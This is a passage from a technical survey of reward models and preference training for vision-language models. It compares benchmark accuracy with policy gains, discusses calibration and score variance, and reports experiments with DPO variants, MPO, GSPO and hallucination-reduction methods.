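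An earlier version of the model, trained on 73,000 examples instead of 436,000, scored 62.1% on VL-RewardBench and 73.8% on Multimodal RewardBench. The extra data raised the VL-RewardBench score by 20 points but did not improve the Multimodal RewardBench score. The extra data may just resemble VL-RewardBench more closely.

The models ranked differently when they had to choose the best of four responses, where chance is 25%. On a new set of 240 image prompts with human rankings, the small model picked the top response 62.5% of the time and GPT-5 87.1%, though GPT-5 had written some of the responses and may favour its own. On videos, neither model scored much above 50%. Scores are also low on the successor to Multimodal RewardBench, where *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports four-task averages of 59.7% for GPT-4o and 64.6% for a 32-billion-parameter model, both used as judges.

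Scores from different papers may not be comparable. The macro average of plain Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VL-RewardBench is 36.9% in Chen and colleagues' table, 49.5% in Wang and colleagues' and 66.7% in Yang, Ma and colleagues'. A general model's accuracy as a judge evidently depends heavily on the prompt and the scoring procedure, and this roughly 30-point difference is larger than the gap between most reward models. Models that output a score should be less sensitive because they produce no verdict to parse, but Skywork-VL Reward's figure for Multimodal RewardBench still varies from 65.7% in one paper to 74.2% in another.

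### From benchmark accuracy to policy quality

Chen and colleagues tested whether more accurate reward models give better policies by training the same policy with several reward models. Each reward model labelled pairs from the same dataset, and they then used DPO to train LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open vision-language model, on the labelled pairs. WildVision and LLaVA-Wilder test open-ended conversation about images. UnifiedReward is the version of UnifiedReward-Think without written reasoning, and IXC-2.5-Reward is another scalar model.

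| Reward model that labelled the pairs | VL-RewardBench, overall | WildVision | LLaVA-Wilder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 54.9 | 67.8 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 50.2% | 67.1 | 76.2 |
| UnifiedReward | 62.8% | 67.8 | 75.0 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 66.2% | 67.9 | 77.0 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 71.5% | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.0% | 68.2 | 77.6 |
| VL-MDR | 73.1% | 68.3 | 77.9 |

The order is almost the same in every column, so the benchmark has some predictive value, but the differences are very small. Using a reward model that scored 73% on VL-RewardBench instead of one that scored 50% added only 1.2 points on WildVision, while using any of the reward models added at least 12. The model that scored 50% did no better than guessing on VL-RewardBench, but it evidently does better than that on ordinary pairs, or training on its labels would have improved the policy very little.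 VL-RewardBench may consist of hard cases that are rare in the data a policy trains on. Because the differences are so small and have no margins of error, the order could also be partly due to luck.

DPO on fixed pairs is an easier test of a reward model than GRPO, because in GRPO the policy generates new responses during training and can learn to produce ones that the reward model overrates. Yang, Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train the same policy with their multi-response reward model and with one that scores each response separately. The multi-response model raised the WildVision win rate by 5.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the other model. On LLaVA-Bench, another conversation test, it raised the score by 4.6 points, while the other model lowered it by 0.8.

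The multi-response design was also more accurate in a comparison on the smaller training set, averaging 64.8% against 54.0% over the six benchmarks. The more accurate reward model therefore also produced a much better policy here, but accuracy may not be the reason. The multi-response model scores the whole group jointly, which may suit GRPO's comparison within a group regardless of benchmark accuracy. When the team built both designs on a different base model, separate scoring was more accurate on all three benchmarks made of image pairs. Training a policy with each of those two reward models would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the reported GRPO runs all use the first base model.

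A better reward model also can't help when the policy has nothing good to offer. Zhang and colleagues had LLaVA-OneVision-7B generate eight responses per prompt and used several reward models to rank them for DPO. Better reward models brought marginal improvements, far smaller than training on human-ranked pairs. On some hard multiple-choice questions, all eight responses were wrong. (The human-ranked pairs contained responses from stronger models, so the human labels don't deserve all the credit.)

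*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) most directly measures the link between a reward model's benchmark score and the results of using it. It concerns preferences that differ from person to person, apparently in text, and ranks reward models by benchmark score and again by the results of best-of-n sampling and PPO. For the best of three benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-n and 0.37 with PPO, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the other two, it was between 0.03 and 0.14. These weak correlations match the finding in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that a much better reward model barely improved the policy. A measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking is much higher, at about 0.92, so the benchmark may be more useful for picking a good reward model than for ordering the rest.

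Even a perfect correlation on today's policies wouldn't show how a reward model behaves when responses are optimized against it. The pairs in these benchmarks come from models that weren't trained against the reward model being tested. Suppose that one response in a thousand contains a quirk that the reward model greatly overrates. The 1,247 pairs of VL-RewardBench would include two or three such responses, which would lower the reward model's accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-1,000 sampling would pick a response with the quirk 63% of the time, and PPO or GRPO would make the quirk more common with every update that rewarded it. To catch this, a benchmark would need human judgments of responses sampled at several points while a policy trains against the reward model.

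## Whether reward scores are calibrated

Ranking accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher. PPO also uses the size of the difference, so a reward model that ranks well can still train the policy poorly if the differences between its scores are too large or too small.

In the standard sense, reward scores are calibrated when the preference probabilities they imply match how often people prefer each response. Researchers also use "calibrated" to mean that scores are comparable across prompts, or that irrelevant features such as length or a confident tone don't shift them.

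### Predicted and observed preferences

Suppose a reward model scores the accurate description of the bicycle 3.6 and the one with the dog 0.6. The gap of 3 implies that 95% of people would choose the accurate description. If people choose the higher-scoring response in only 73% of pairs with gaps of about 3, the model is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this mismatch over a whole dataset. Researchers sort the pairs into bins by the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response, then compare the average prediction in each bin with what people chose:

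$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\, \big|\bar{p}_b - f_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of pairs in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, $\bar{p}_b$ is the average prediction and $f_b$ is the share of pairs in which people preferred the higher-scoring response.

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It divides every score by one number, the temperature. Developers choose the temperature that minimises the pairwise loss on pairs held out from training. In this invented example, the best temperature is about 3.

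| Pairs | Predicted | Observed | Predicted after dividing scores by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 73% | 73% |
| 400 | 60% | 53% | 53% |

The ECE falls from 0.16 to almost zero, and no ranking changes. But if a reward model is overconfident about counting and underconfident about safety, a single temperature that corrects one makes the other worse. A low ECE also doesn't make a reward useful. A model that gives every response the same score and breaks ties at random predicts 50% for every pair and is right half the time, so it is calibrated even though its scores can't rank responses.

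The multimodal benchmark accuracies in the previous section don't measure this kind of calibration, because dividing all of a model's scores by 3 would leave its accuracy unchanged. Researchers could compute an ECE from labelled benchmark pairs for any model that outputs scores, but the result would depend on how they selected the pairs. For example, the filtering Chen and colleagues used for VL-MDR probably removes many near ties, so a reward model trained on the remaining pairs may predict more agreement than people show.

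### What a wrong scale does to each method

Under the KL-regularised objective, tripling the reward is equivalent to dividing β by three:

$$\mathbb{E}[3r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}} = 3\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \tfrac{\beta}{3} D_{\text{KL}}\right)$$

At β = 1, the calibrated gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the accurate description against the other by 2.7, while the overconfident gap of 3 multiplies them by 20. Developers who choose β by testing the resulting policies will correct for this without noticing, because a larger β will work better. The error does more harm if they copy β from a project with a different reward model, or if the overconfidence varies between prompts, which no single β can correct.

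GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so tripling the scores has no effect, but this also discards real differences in scale. Four descriptions with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 receive advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, and so do four with scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. If the second four are all correct and differ only in wording, training still pushes the policy towards whichever wording happens to score highest, as strongly as if the scores were far apart. A verifiable reward would give all four the same score, so training would not favour any of them.

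DPO has no separate score to recalibrate before the policy is trained. Developers can apply a temperature to the implicit rewards after training, which corrects the predicted probabilities but doesn't change the policy. They have to train again with a different β or loss to change the policy. DPO is also prone to overconfidence because a single label per pair lets the log-ratios grow without limit.

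### Comparing scores across prompts

Preference pairs leave an unknown constant in each prompt's scores, so scores for different prompts are not comparable. This rarely affects policy training, because the constant cancels in the optimal policy, GRPO subtracts it with the group's average, and PPO's value model can learn it as part of the expected reward. It matters when developers use absolute scores, as Wang and colleagues did for Skywork-VL Reward when they had GPT-4o replace chosen responses that scored low.

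DPO leaves the same freedom in the implicit reward. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, remove it by giving each log-ratio a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log \sigma(h_w - h_l) + \left(h_w - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(h_l + \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. At β = 0.1, the targets are +5 and −5. Log-ratios of −5 and −15 have the same DPO loss as the targets but incur a penalty of 200.

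Xiao and colleagues describe their method as calibrating the implicit reward against the true one. But when they have only preference pairs, they set the true rewards to +½ and −½ for every pair. A near tie then gets the same target as a pair on which everyone agrees, so the method doesn't calibrate preference probabilities in the standard sense.

It did improve results for a text model with 7 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. The scores are percentages.

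| Training | GSM8K (school maths) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 28.1 | 3.2 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 10.5 |
| SLiC | 33.7 | 12.5 |
| Cal-DPO | 34.9 | 21.7 |

The implicit reward of the chosen responses fell below zero during training with DPO but stayed positive with Cal-DPO. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this difference explains Cal-DPO's improvement in maths, where the chosen response is often the correct answer. But SLiC, which doesn't fix the level of either log-ratio, came within about a point of Cal-DPO on GSM8K. The evidence for fixed targets is stronger on IFEval.

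The targets also don't suit every pair. At β = 0.1, Cal-DPO's target for each chosen response is 148 times its probability under the reference model, even if the response was only the better of two bad descriptions. For short answers about images, the target can be impossible to reach. If the reference model already answers "seven" 30% of the time, the probability can rise by at most a factor of 3.3, and the penalty will keep pushing the policy towards certainty.

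### Length and stated confidence

Temperature scaling can't remove a bias towards long answers, because it never changes a ranking. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes a correction that can. For each response, the method takes the responses closest in length and fits a line relating score to length, giving the nearest ones the most weight. It then refits the line with less weight on outliers. The fitted value estimates the score that length alone would predict, and the method subtracts it from the response's original score.

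Suppose a 120-word description scores 1.4 and a 40-word one scores 1.0, while responses of about those lengths typically score 1.2 and 0.5. Subtracting the typical score for each length gives corrected scores of 0.2 and 0.5, so the shorter description now ranks first.

The correction assumes that length is unrelated to quality. If longer descriptions do cover more of the image, the correction removes reward they deserve. Fitting one curve to responses from many prompts can also mix up the effect of length with the unknown constants, since some prompts call for longer answers.

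A response's stated confidence can also distort its score. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took responses from RewardBench, a text benchmark for reward models, and made two copies of each, one with a random confidence rating from 7 to 10 and the other with one from 0 to 3. Reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher rating higher, whether the benchmark had labeled the response chosen or rejected. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained model had the same bias, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid it.

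Leng and colleagues propose two corrections for PPO. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on chosen responses and low stated confidence on rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence rating, scores the answer by itself, and then adjusts that score $\hat{r}$:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores. With an average of 0.4 and a stated confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores 1.0 receives 1.48, and one that scores 0.1 receives −0.14. High confidence therefore raises the reward for answers that score above average and lowers it for those that score below. But the running average covers many prompts, so PPO-C needs scores that are comparable across prompts. On prompts where the unknown constant is high, a wrong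 answer can score above average, and PPO-C will then reward it for confidence.

The corresponding fix for DPO, Calibrated DPO (CDPO), adds PPO-M's comparisons to the DPO loss. (It is unrelated to conservative DPO, which has the same initials.) The table gives results for Mistral-7B, a text model, when it reasoned before answering. ECE here compares the policy's stated confidence with how often its answers are correct, so it doesn't measure whether the reward's preference probabilities are calibrated.

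| Training | GSM8K, ECE | GSM8K, accuracy | CommonsenseQA, ECE | CommonsenseQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.41 | 57.9% | 0.19 | 75.2% |
| PPO | 0.41 | 58.0% | 0.19 | 77.0% |
| PPO-M | 0.34 | 59.8% | 0.12 | 76.7% |
| PPO-C | 0.38 | 60.7% | 0.13 | 77.4% |
| DPO | 0.42 | 57.2% | 0.18 | 76.3% |
| DPO, then DPO on the calibration data | 0.35 | 59.9% | 0.09 | 77.6% |
| DPO, then CDPO | 0.19 | 61.6% | 0.07 | 76.3% |

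An ECE of 0.41 at 58% accuracy is about what a model would get if it assigned near-100% confidence to every answer. The SFT model was already this overconfident, so in these tests preference training mostly left the overconfidence in place. CDPO reduced ECE the most, but some of its gain came from extra training data. Ordinary DPO on the same data achieved about a third of the improvement on GSM8K and four-fifths on CommonsenseQA.

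### Why the spread of scores matters

A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, which means that the scores differ little across the responses the current policy generates for a prompt.

Suppose the policy usually gives one of three responses, which are equally likely and listed here from worst to best.

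| | Worst | Middle | Best | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Second reward model | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 2 of 3 | 0.08 |

The first model may use the rest of its range for responses the policy almost never generates, such as gibberish. In that case, rescaling its scores to a standard range would not help.

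Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start. The variances in the table differ by a factor of about 1,200, so this minimum is about ten times longer for the more accurate model. The gradient is tiny when the variance is low, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly during training.

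They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, that a perfectly accurate reward model can train the policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This is possible because the inaccurate model can still score one good response far above the rest, which is enough to move the policy towards it.

The variance of the reward scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model might clearly separate the responses of a weak policy, some of which contain obvious hallucinations, yet give nearly equal scores to all of a stronger policy's responses. Benchmark accuracy on a fixed set of responses can't measure this. In experiments with text models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy reward with higher variance could produce a better policy than training on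 the true reward.

A large spread can also do harm. If a reward model greatly overrates confident answers, its scores will be widely spread, and the policy will learn to sound confident sooner. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which should offset a small spread there, although Razin and colleagues report that the practical implications of their theory hold for GRPO too. When a reward model only labels pairs for DPO, the spread has no direct effect because DPO uses only the order of the scores.

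### Score gaps and implicit rewards in multimodal training

Zhang and colleagues use the size of score gaps to adjust DPO. Their method, MM-DPO, trains on every pair of differently ranked responses to a prompt, including near ties. To give clear-cut pairs more influence, it uses dynamic reward scaling, which sets β separately for each pair from the gap $\delta$ between the scores that MM-RLHF-Reward gives the two responses:

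$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\big(1 + w(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

With the defaults of $\beta_0 = 0.1$ and $w = k = 0.5$, β is 0.10 for a gap of zero, 0.12 for a gap of 1 and 0.14 for a gap of 3, and it never exceeds 0.15. If overconfidence turned a true gap of 1 into a gap of 3, β would rise by only 16%. The cap limits both the harm from poor calibration and the benefit from good calibration.

At the start of training, the size of DPO's update is proportional to β, so clear-cut pairs get updates up to 50% larger. Their updates also shrink sooner, because with a larger β, a smaller difference between the two log-ratios is enough to reach a given predicted preference. Reaching 73% takes a difference of 10 at β = 0.10 but only 6.7 at β = 0.15.

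In ablations with LLaVA-OneVision-7B on a fifth of the data, the method generally improved results across several values of $w$ and $k$, as long as the two weren't both very large or both very small. Zhang and colleagues also tried setting β from DPO's implicit reward, as some methods for text models do, but this didn't work. They suggest that either people had ranked the data carefully, leaving little noise to correct, or the implicit reward may have been too unreliable on multimodal data.

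The implicit reward has worked better for choosing between a model's own responses. In *IRIS*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, on 5,700 examples. The model then generated five responses to each prompt, and they paired the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. No person or other model judged the responses. They trained the model on these preference pairs, then repeated the process once.

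The score starts from the average log-ratio per token between the current model and its predecessor. Li and colleagues compute this once with the image, as $r_{\text{image}}$, and once without it, as $r_{\text{text}}$, then combine the two:

$$S = r_{\text{image}} - 0.7 \max(0,\; r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}})$$

Suppose both bicycle descriptions have an $r_{\text{image}}$ of 0.02. If $r_{\text{text}}$ is 0.01 for the accurate description and 0.05 for the one with the dog, their scores are 0.020 and −0.001. The description with the dog scores lower because training has raised its probability more without the image than with it, which suggests that the description is based on what photos of bicycles usually contain.

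IRIS requires much less of the implicit reward than dynamic scaling does, because it only uses the reward to order five responses to the same prompt. Neither the reward's scale nor a constant shared by all the scores for that prompt affects the order. The responses also come from the model itself, whereas stronger models wrote most of those in Zhang and colleagues' data. These differences may explain why the implicit reward helped in IRIS but failed in dynamic scaling. Unknown constants can still affect IRIS's penalty. $r_{\text{text}}$ and $r_{\text{image}}$ are computed from different inputs, so their constants can differ, which makes the point at which the penalty begins partly arbitrary.

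On Object HalBench, which tests image descriptions for objects that aren't in the image, the 7-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate fell from 54.7% to 8.7%. The initial fine-tuning alone brought the rate down to 24.0%. The training loss includes a term that makes the chosen response more likely with the original image than with a corrupted one. Without this term, the final rate was 19.3%.

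The choice of score made a difference as well.

| Score used to choose the pairs | Hallucination rate after two rounds |
|---|---|
| Log-ratio without the image | 15.2% |
| Log-ratio with the image | 14.1% |
| Combined score | 8.6% |

Choosing pairs by the log-ratio computed without the image worked almost as well as choosing them by the image-based log-ratio alone. Much of the improvement evidently doesn't depend on a score that can recognise hallucinations. A run with randomly chosen pairs would show how much the score contributes. The combined score did clearly better, which suggests that the difference between the two log-ratios contains information about hallucination that neither provides alone.

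## Experiments comparing the methods on multimodal models

Vision-language models in 2024 often answered less accurately when they reasoned first. InternVL2-8B, an open model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, scored 58.3% on MathVista, a benchmark of maths problems with images, when it answered directly and 56.8% when it wrote out its reasoning. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, attribute this to supervised fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token of a response whose earlier tokens are all correct. In use, it continues its own text, which may contain mistakes. This mismatch has little effect on a one-word answer but grows over a long chain of reasoning. Preference training on responses that the model generated itself could reduce the mismatch.

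### Making pairs with and without an answer key

The team built MMPR, a dataset of about 3 million preference pairs, without human labelling. About 2.5 million concern questions with a known answer. InternVL2 models generated up to 32 solutions to each question, and a rule compared their final answers with the known one. Solutions with the right answer became chosen responses, and those with a wrong answer or no clear answer became rejected ones. This turns a verifiable reward into preference pairs, so it needs no learned reward model. But it keeps the main weakness of checking only the final answer, since a solution in which two mistakes cancel out still counts as chosen.

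The team left general questions about photos and documents out of this part of the dataset. The known answer to such a question is often a single word, so a rule can mark a full sentence or a synonym as wrong. The resulting pair would train the model to avoid a correct response.

The other 750,000 pairs come from dropout next-token prediction (DropoutNTP), which needs no answer key. Suppose the model describes the bicycle photo as "A bicycle leans against a brick wall. Its basket is empty." DropoutNTP cuts the description in half and has the model finish it without seeing the image. The model might write "Its basket holds a small dog", because baskets in photos often hold something. The original description becomes the chosen response, and the version with the new ending becomes the rejected one.

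DropoutNTP assumes that the original response is better and doesn't check. If the original already mentioned the dog, it would still be the chosen response. On average, though, the labels seem good enough. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared DropoutNTP with RLAIF-V, which splits each response into claims and verifies each one. They kept RLAIF-V's prompts and chosen responses and replaced only the rejected ones. InternVL2-8B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 18.4% to 7.6% with DropoutNTP and to 7.3% with RLAIF-V's own pairs. In one test, DropoutNTP generated 571 tokens per pair, compared with 993 for RLAIF-V.

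The position of the cut affected the hallucination rate, which was 9.3% when the model kept only the first quarter of the original response and 11.6% when it kept the first three-quarters. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that a long ending written without the image is too obviously worse than the original, while a short one is too similar to it.

Response length is also a possible shortcut in MMPR. Chosen responses are longer than rejected ones in the pairs without an answer key (an average of 211 tokens versus 171), but shorter in the pairs with one (300 versus 351). A policy could therefore lower its loss a little by writing longer descriptions and shorter solutions, even if they were no more accurate.

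### The terms in the MPO loss

Plain DPO worked poorly on this kind of data. Models trained with it sometimes repeated themselves and failed to give sensible reasoning. Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO) adds two terms to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$$

The middle term comes from Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which judges each response separately instead of comparing the two:

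$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h_w - \delta) - \log \sigma\big(-(\beta h_l - \delta)\big)$$

As before, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The threshold $\delta$ is a moving average of recent implicit rewards. The loss is low when the chosen response's implicit reward is well above this average and the rejected response's is well below it.

The last term is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the chosen response, divided by its length:

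$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = -\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

In the bicycle example, log-ratios of +5 and −5 give the same DPO loss as −5 and −15. With β at 0.1 and $\delta$ at zero, the BCO loss is lower in the first case (0.95) than in the second (1.18). But $\delta$ tracks the average implicit reward, which changes as the policy trains. If every pair drifts down in the same way, this average falls to −1, and the BCO loss in the second case drops to 0.95. BCO therefore discourages a chosen response's implicit reward from falling relative to those of other responses, but doesn't prevent all of them from falling together.

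The language-modelling term penalizes a shared fall in the log-ratios. For a 100-token description, it is 0.10 higher at a log-ratio of −5 than at +5, regardless of what happens to the other pairs.

### Which terms help

Wang, Chen and colleagues compared losses by training InternVL2-8B on pairs made from the training questions of M3CoT, a benchmark of multi-step questions about images from several subjects. The table gives accuracy on M3CoT's test questions.

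| Training | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 57.0% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 65.7% | 68.5% |
| DPO | 75.8% | 72.7% |
| BCO | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| DPO and BCO | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| DPO and language modelling | 76.4% | 78.9% |
| MPO (all three terms) | 77.7% | 79.1% |

Plain DPO beat supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses, so the model learned from the rejected responses too. But it still had the original problem of doing worse when it reasoned first. Adding the language-modelling term raised accuracy with reasoning by 6.2 points, and adding BCO as well raised it by only another 0.2.

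The results of Wang, Chen and colleagues don't clearly support their conclusion that the language-modelling term is the key to better reasoning. BCO alone reached 78.4%, and adding the term made no difference. DPO with BCO reached 78.5%. Adding the term to conservative DPO, which allows for wrong labels, lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 74.2%. Plain DPO did need some correction here, but adding either of MPO's extra terms provided most of it. BCO's success also casts doubt on the idea that DPO fails simply because all the chosen responses lose probability, since BCO's moving threshold allows that too.

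The reference model also affected results. TR-DPO, a variant that updates the reference model every few steps, reached 75.9% with direct answers but only 66.8% with reasoning. Wang, Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the reference model frozen. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on text, slowly updating it helped PPO, but PPO was also training on fresh responses, which may make a frozen reference model less important.

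On the full MMPR dataset, MPO had no consistent advantage over DPO with language modelling. MPO scored higher on MathVista (67.0% versus 66.4%) and on MathVision, a harder maths benchmark (25.7% versus 23.4%). It scored lower on M3CoT (79.2% versus 80.4%) and on MMVet, a test of general questions about images (56.2 versus 58.3).

MPO's improvement also generalises less than its largest gain suggests. InternVL2-8B's M3CoT score rose by 20 points, but some of MMPR's questions come from M3CoT. The model gained 8.7 points on MathVista and 2.8 on MMMU, which tests university-level knowledge across many subjects. With MPO, the larger InternVL2-76B improved from 58.3% to 64.4% on MMMU and from 67.5% to 70.9% on MathVista.

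### MPO, online reinforcement learning, or both

*InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared MPO, which trains on responses generated beforehand, with online reinforcement learning on the same starting model. It then tested applying the two in sequence, which it calls Cascade RL.

Their online method is Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). It generates a group of responses to each question and calculates each one's advantage, $\hat{A}_i$, as GRPO does. GSPO differs in how it measures the change in the policy. PPO and GRPO compute a probability ratio for every token, while GSPO computes one for the whole response:

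$$\log s_i = \frac{\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}}{|y_i|}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{new}}$ and $\ell_{\text{old}}$ are the response's log-probabilities under the updated policy and under the policy that generated it, and $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens. The ratio $s_i$ is therefore the geometric mean of the token ratios. Training maximises the average of

$$\min\big(s_i \hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(s_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

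over the group. Suppose that one token in a successful response of 100 tokens becomes three times likelier and the rest don't change. With ε = 0.2, GRPO clips that token's ratio and goes on training the other 99. In GSPO, $s_i$ rises only to 1.011, so nothing is clipped. When GSPO does clip, it stops the whole response from contributing. A useful ε also has to be much smaller than PPO's, because at ε = 0.2 a 100-token response could become 83 million times likelier before clipping began.

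Wang, Gao and colleagues define GSPO with a general reward $r(x,y)$ without specifying a scorer. The reward was most likely an answer check, because they selected questions for this stage by how often earlier sampled solutions had been correct, keeping those with accuracy between 20% and 80%. This selection reduces wasted sampling, since every advantage is zero when all the answers in a group are correct. With groups of eight, that happens in about two-thirds of groups if the model is right 95% of the time, but in only a sixth if it is right 80% of the time. If the reward was an answer check, the experiment provides no evidence about learned reward models.

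The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the average over seven reasoning and maths benchmarks, three of which appear separately.

| Training after SFT | GPU hours | MathVision | WeMath | LogicVista | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4 | 46.0 | 53.9 | 53.6 |
| MPO | 300 | 52.6 | 47.7 | 58.6 | 56.3 |
| GSPO, one episode | 5,500 | 51.6 | 48.9 | 54.8 | 57.3 |
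| GSPO, two episodes | 11,000 | 51.6 | 54.1 | 57.0 | 58.2 |
| MPO, then GSPO | 5,800 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 57.3 | 60.3 |

MPO produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from one episode of GSPO in about a twentieth of the GPU time. The difference in GPU time is probably smaller in practice, because MPO reused solutions that other models had already generated, and its 300 hours are unlikely to include generating them. A developer who had to create the pairs from scratch would need more GPU time, but could spread it over several models by reusing the pairs.

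The two stages also had different strengths. MPO did better than one episode of GSPO on MathVision and LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning, and GSPO did better on the other five benchmarks. MPO alone raised the average by 2.7 points and GSPO alone by 3.7, a total of 6.4, while MPO followed by GSPO raised it by 6.7. Wang, Gao and colleagues argue that MPO prepares the model for online training by giving it better responses to learn from, but these averages show little benefit beyond the sum of the separate gains.

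A second episode of GSPO was a poor use of computing time by comparison. It added 0.9 points, mostly from WeMath, another maths benchmark, while accuracy on MMMU fell from 73.8% to 72.0%.

It would be wrong to read the table as a test of a direct loss against a reinforcement-learning loss, because much else changed.

| | MPO stage | GSPO stage |
|---|---|---|
| Data | about 200,000 preference pairs | about 70,000 questions, some from added datasets |
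| Responses | generated beforehand | generated by the current policy |
| Reference model | part of the DPO and BCO terms | none |
| Imitation of chosen responses | yes | no |
| GPU hours | 300 | 5,500 per episode |

As in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments on text, GSPO's higher score could come from fresh responses rather than from the loss. Running MPO online on the same 70,000 questions would test this. The table also has no run that gives MPO more pairs or more passes through them, so it doesn't show what score offline training could have reached with 5,500 hours.

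The pattern held at other sizes.

| Model size | After SFT | After MPO | After MPO and GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25.7 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| 2B | 38.5 | 41.1 | 50.7 |
| 4B | 49.4 | 52.3 | 57.4 |
| 8B | 53.6 | 56.3 | 60.3 |
| 14B | 54.9 | 56.6 | 62.0 |
| 30B (3B active) | 52.7 | 56.1 | 59.0 |
| 38B | 57.7 | 61.4 | 66.0 |
| 241B (28B active) | 60.4 | 62.4 | 66.9 |

The online stage improved scores more than MPO did at every size except 30B. It raised WeMath scores by about 10 points on average but lowered LogicVista scores for five of the eight models, including a four-point drop at 30B. All seven benchmarks have questions with definite answers, so the gains may not extend to describing a photo or avoiding hallucinations.

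VisualPRM, the process reward model described earlier, raised the finished 8B model's average score from 60.3 to 62.4 without further training, by choosing among several of its responses. The LogicVista score, which had fallen 1.3 points in the online stage, rose from 57.3 to 62.6. The MMMU score didn't change.

### Offline and online pairs with the same loss

*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, an older study from Apple, comes closer to isolating the effect of using responses newly generated by the policy, because it uses the DPO loss throughout. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA 1.6-7B, then a widely used open vision-language model. For offline DPO, they used POVID, a dataset of 17,000 pairs in which GPT-4V inserted mistakes into correct responses. For online DPO, the policy generated new responses to POVID's prompts, and the larger LLaVA 1.6-34B ranked them.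 A mixed version drew each pair from one source or the other with equal probability.

They also developed their own method of making rejected responses, bias-driven hallucination sampling (BDHS). It splits each sentence of a correct response at a random point and has the model rewrite the ending while 99% of the image's internal representation is hidden. BDHS resembles DropoutNTP, but it starts each sentence again from the correct text, so the rejected response stays close to the original. If the meaning barely changes, BDHS tries again. The rewriting can happen before training, or during training with the current policy.

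| Training | POPE | MMHALBench-V | LLaVABench | MMVet | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| Offline DPO, POVID | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 40.6 | 73.5 |
| Online DPO, ranked by the 34B model | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 43.3 | 68.5 |
| Mixed DPO | 88.0 | 3.10 | 82.8 | 42.8 | 74.5 |
| Offline DPO, BDHS (5,000 pairs) | 88.8 | 2.71 | 86.3 | 43.4 | 75.6 |
| Online DPO, BDHS (5,000 pairs) | 88.8 | 2.99 | 85.0 | 43.1 | 74.1 |

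POPE and MMHALBench-V test for hallucinations, LLaVABench tests open-ended answers, and object recall measures how many of the objects in an image a description mentions. Higher is better in every column. Amirloo and colleagues included recall because a model can hallucinate less simply by writing less. Offline DPO on POVID improved both recall and the hallucination scores, so shorter descriptions don't explain its improvement.

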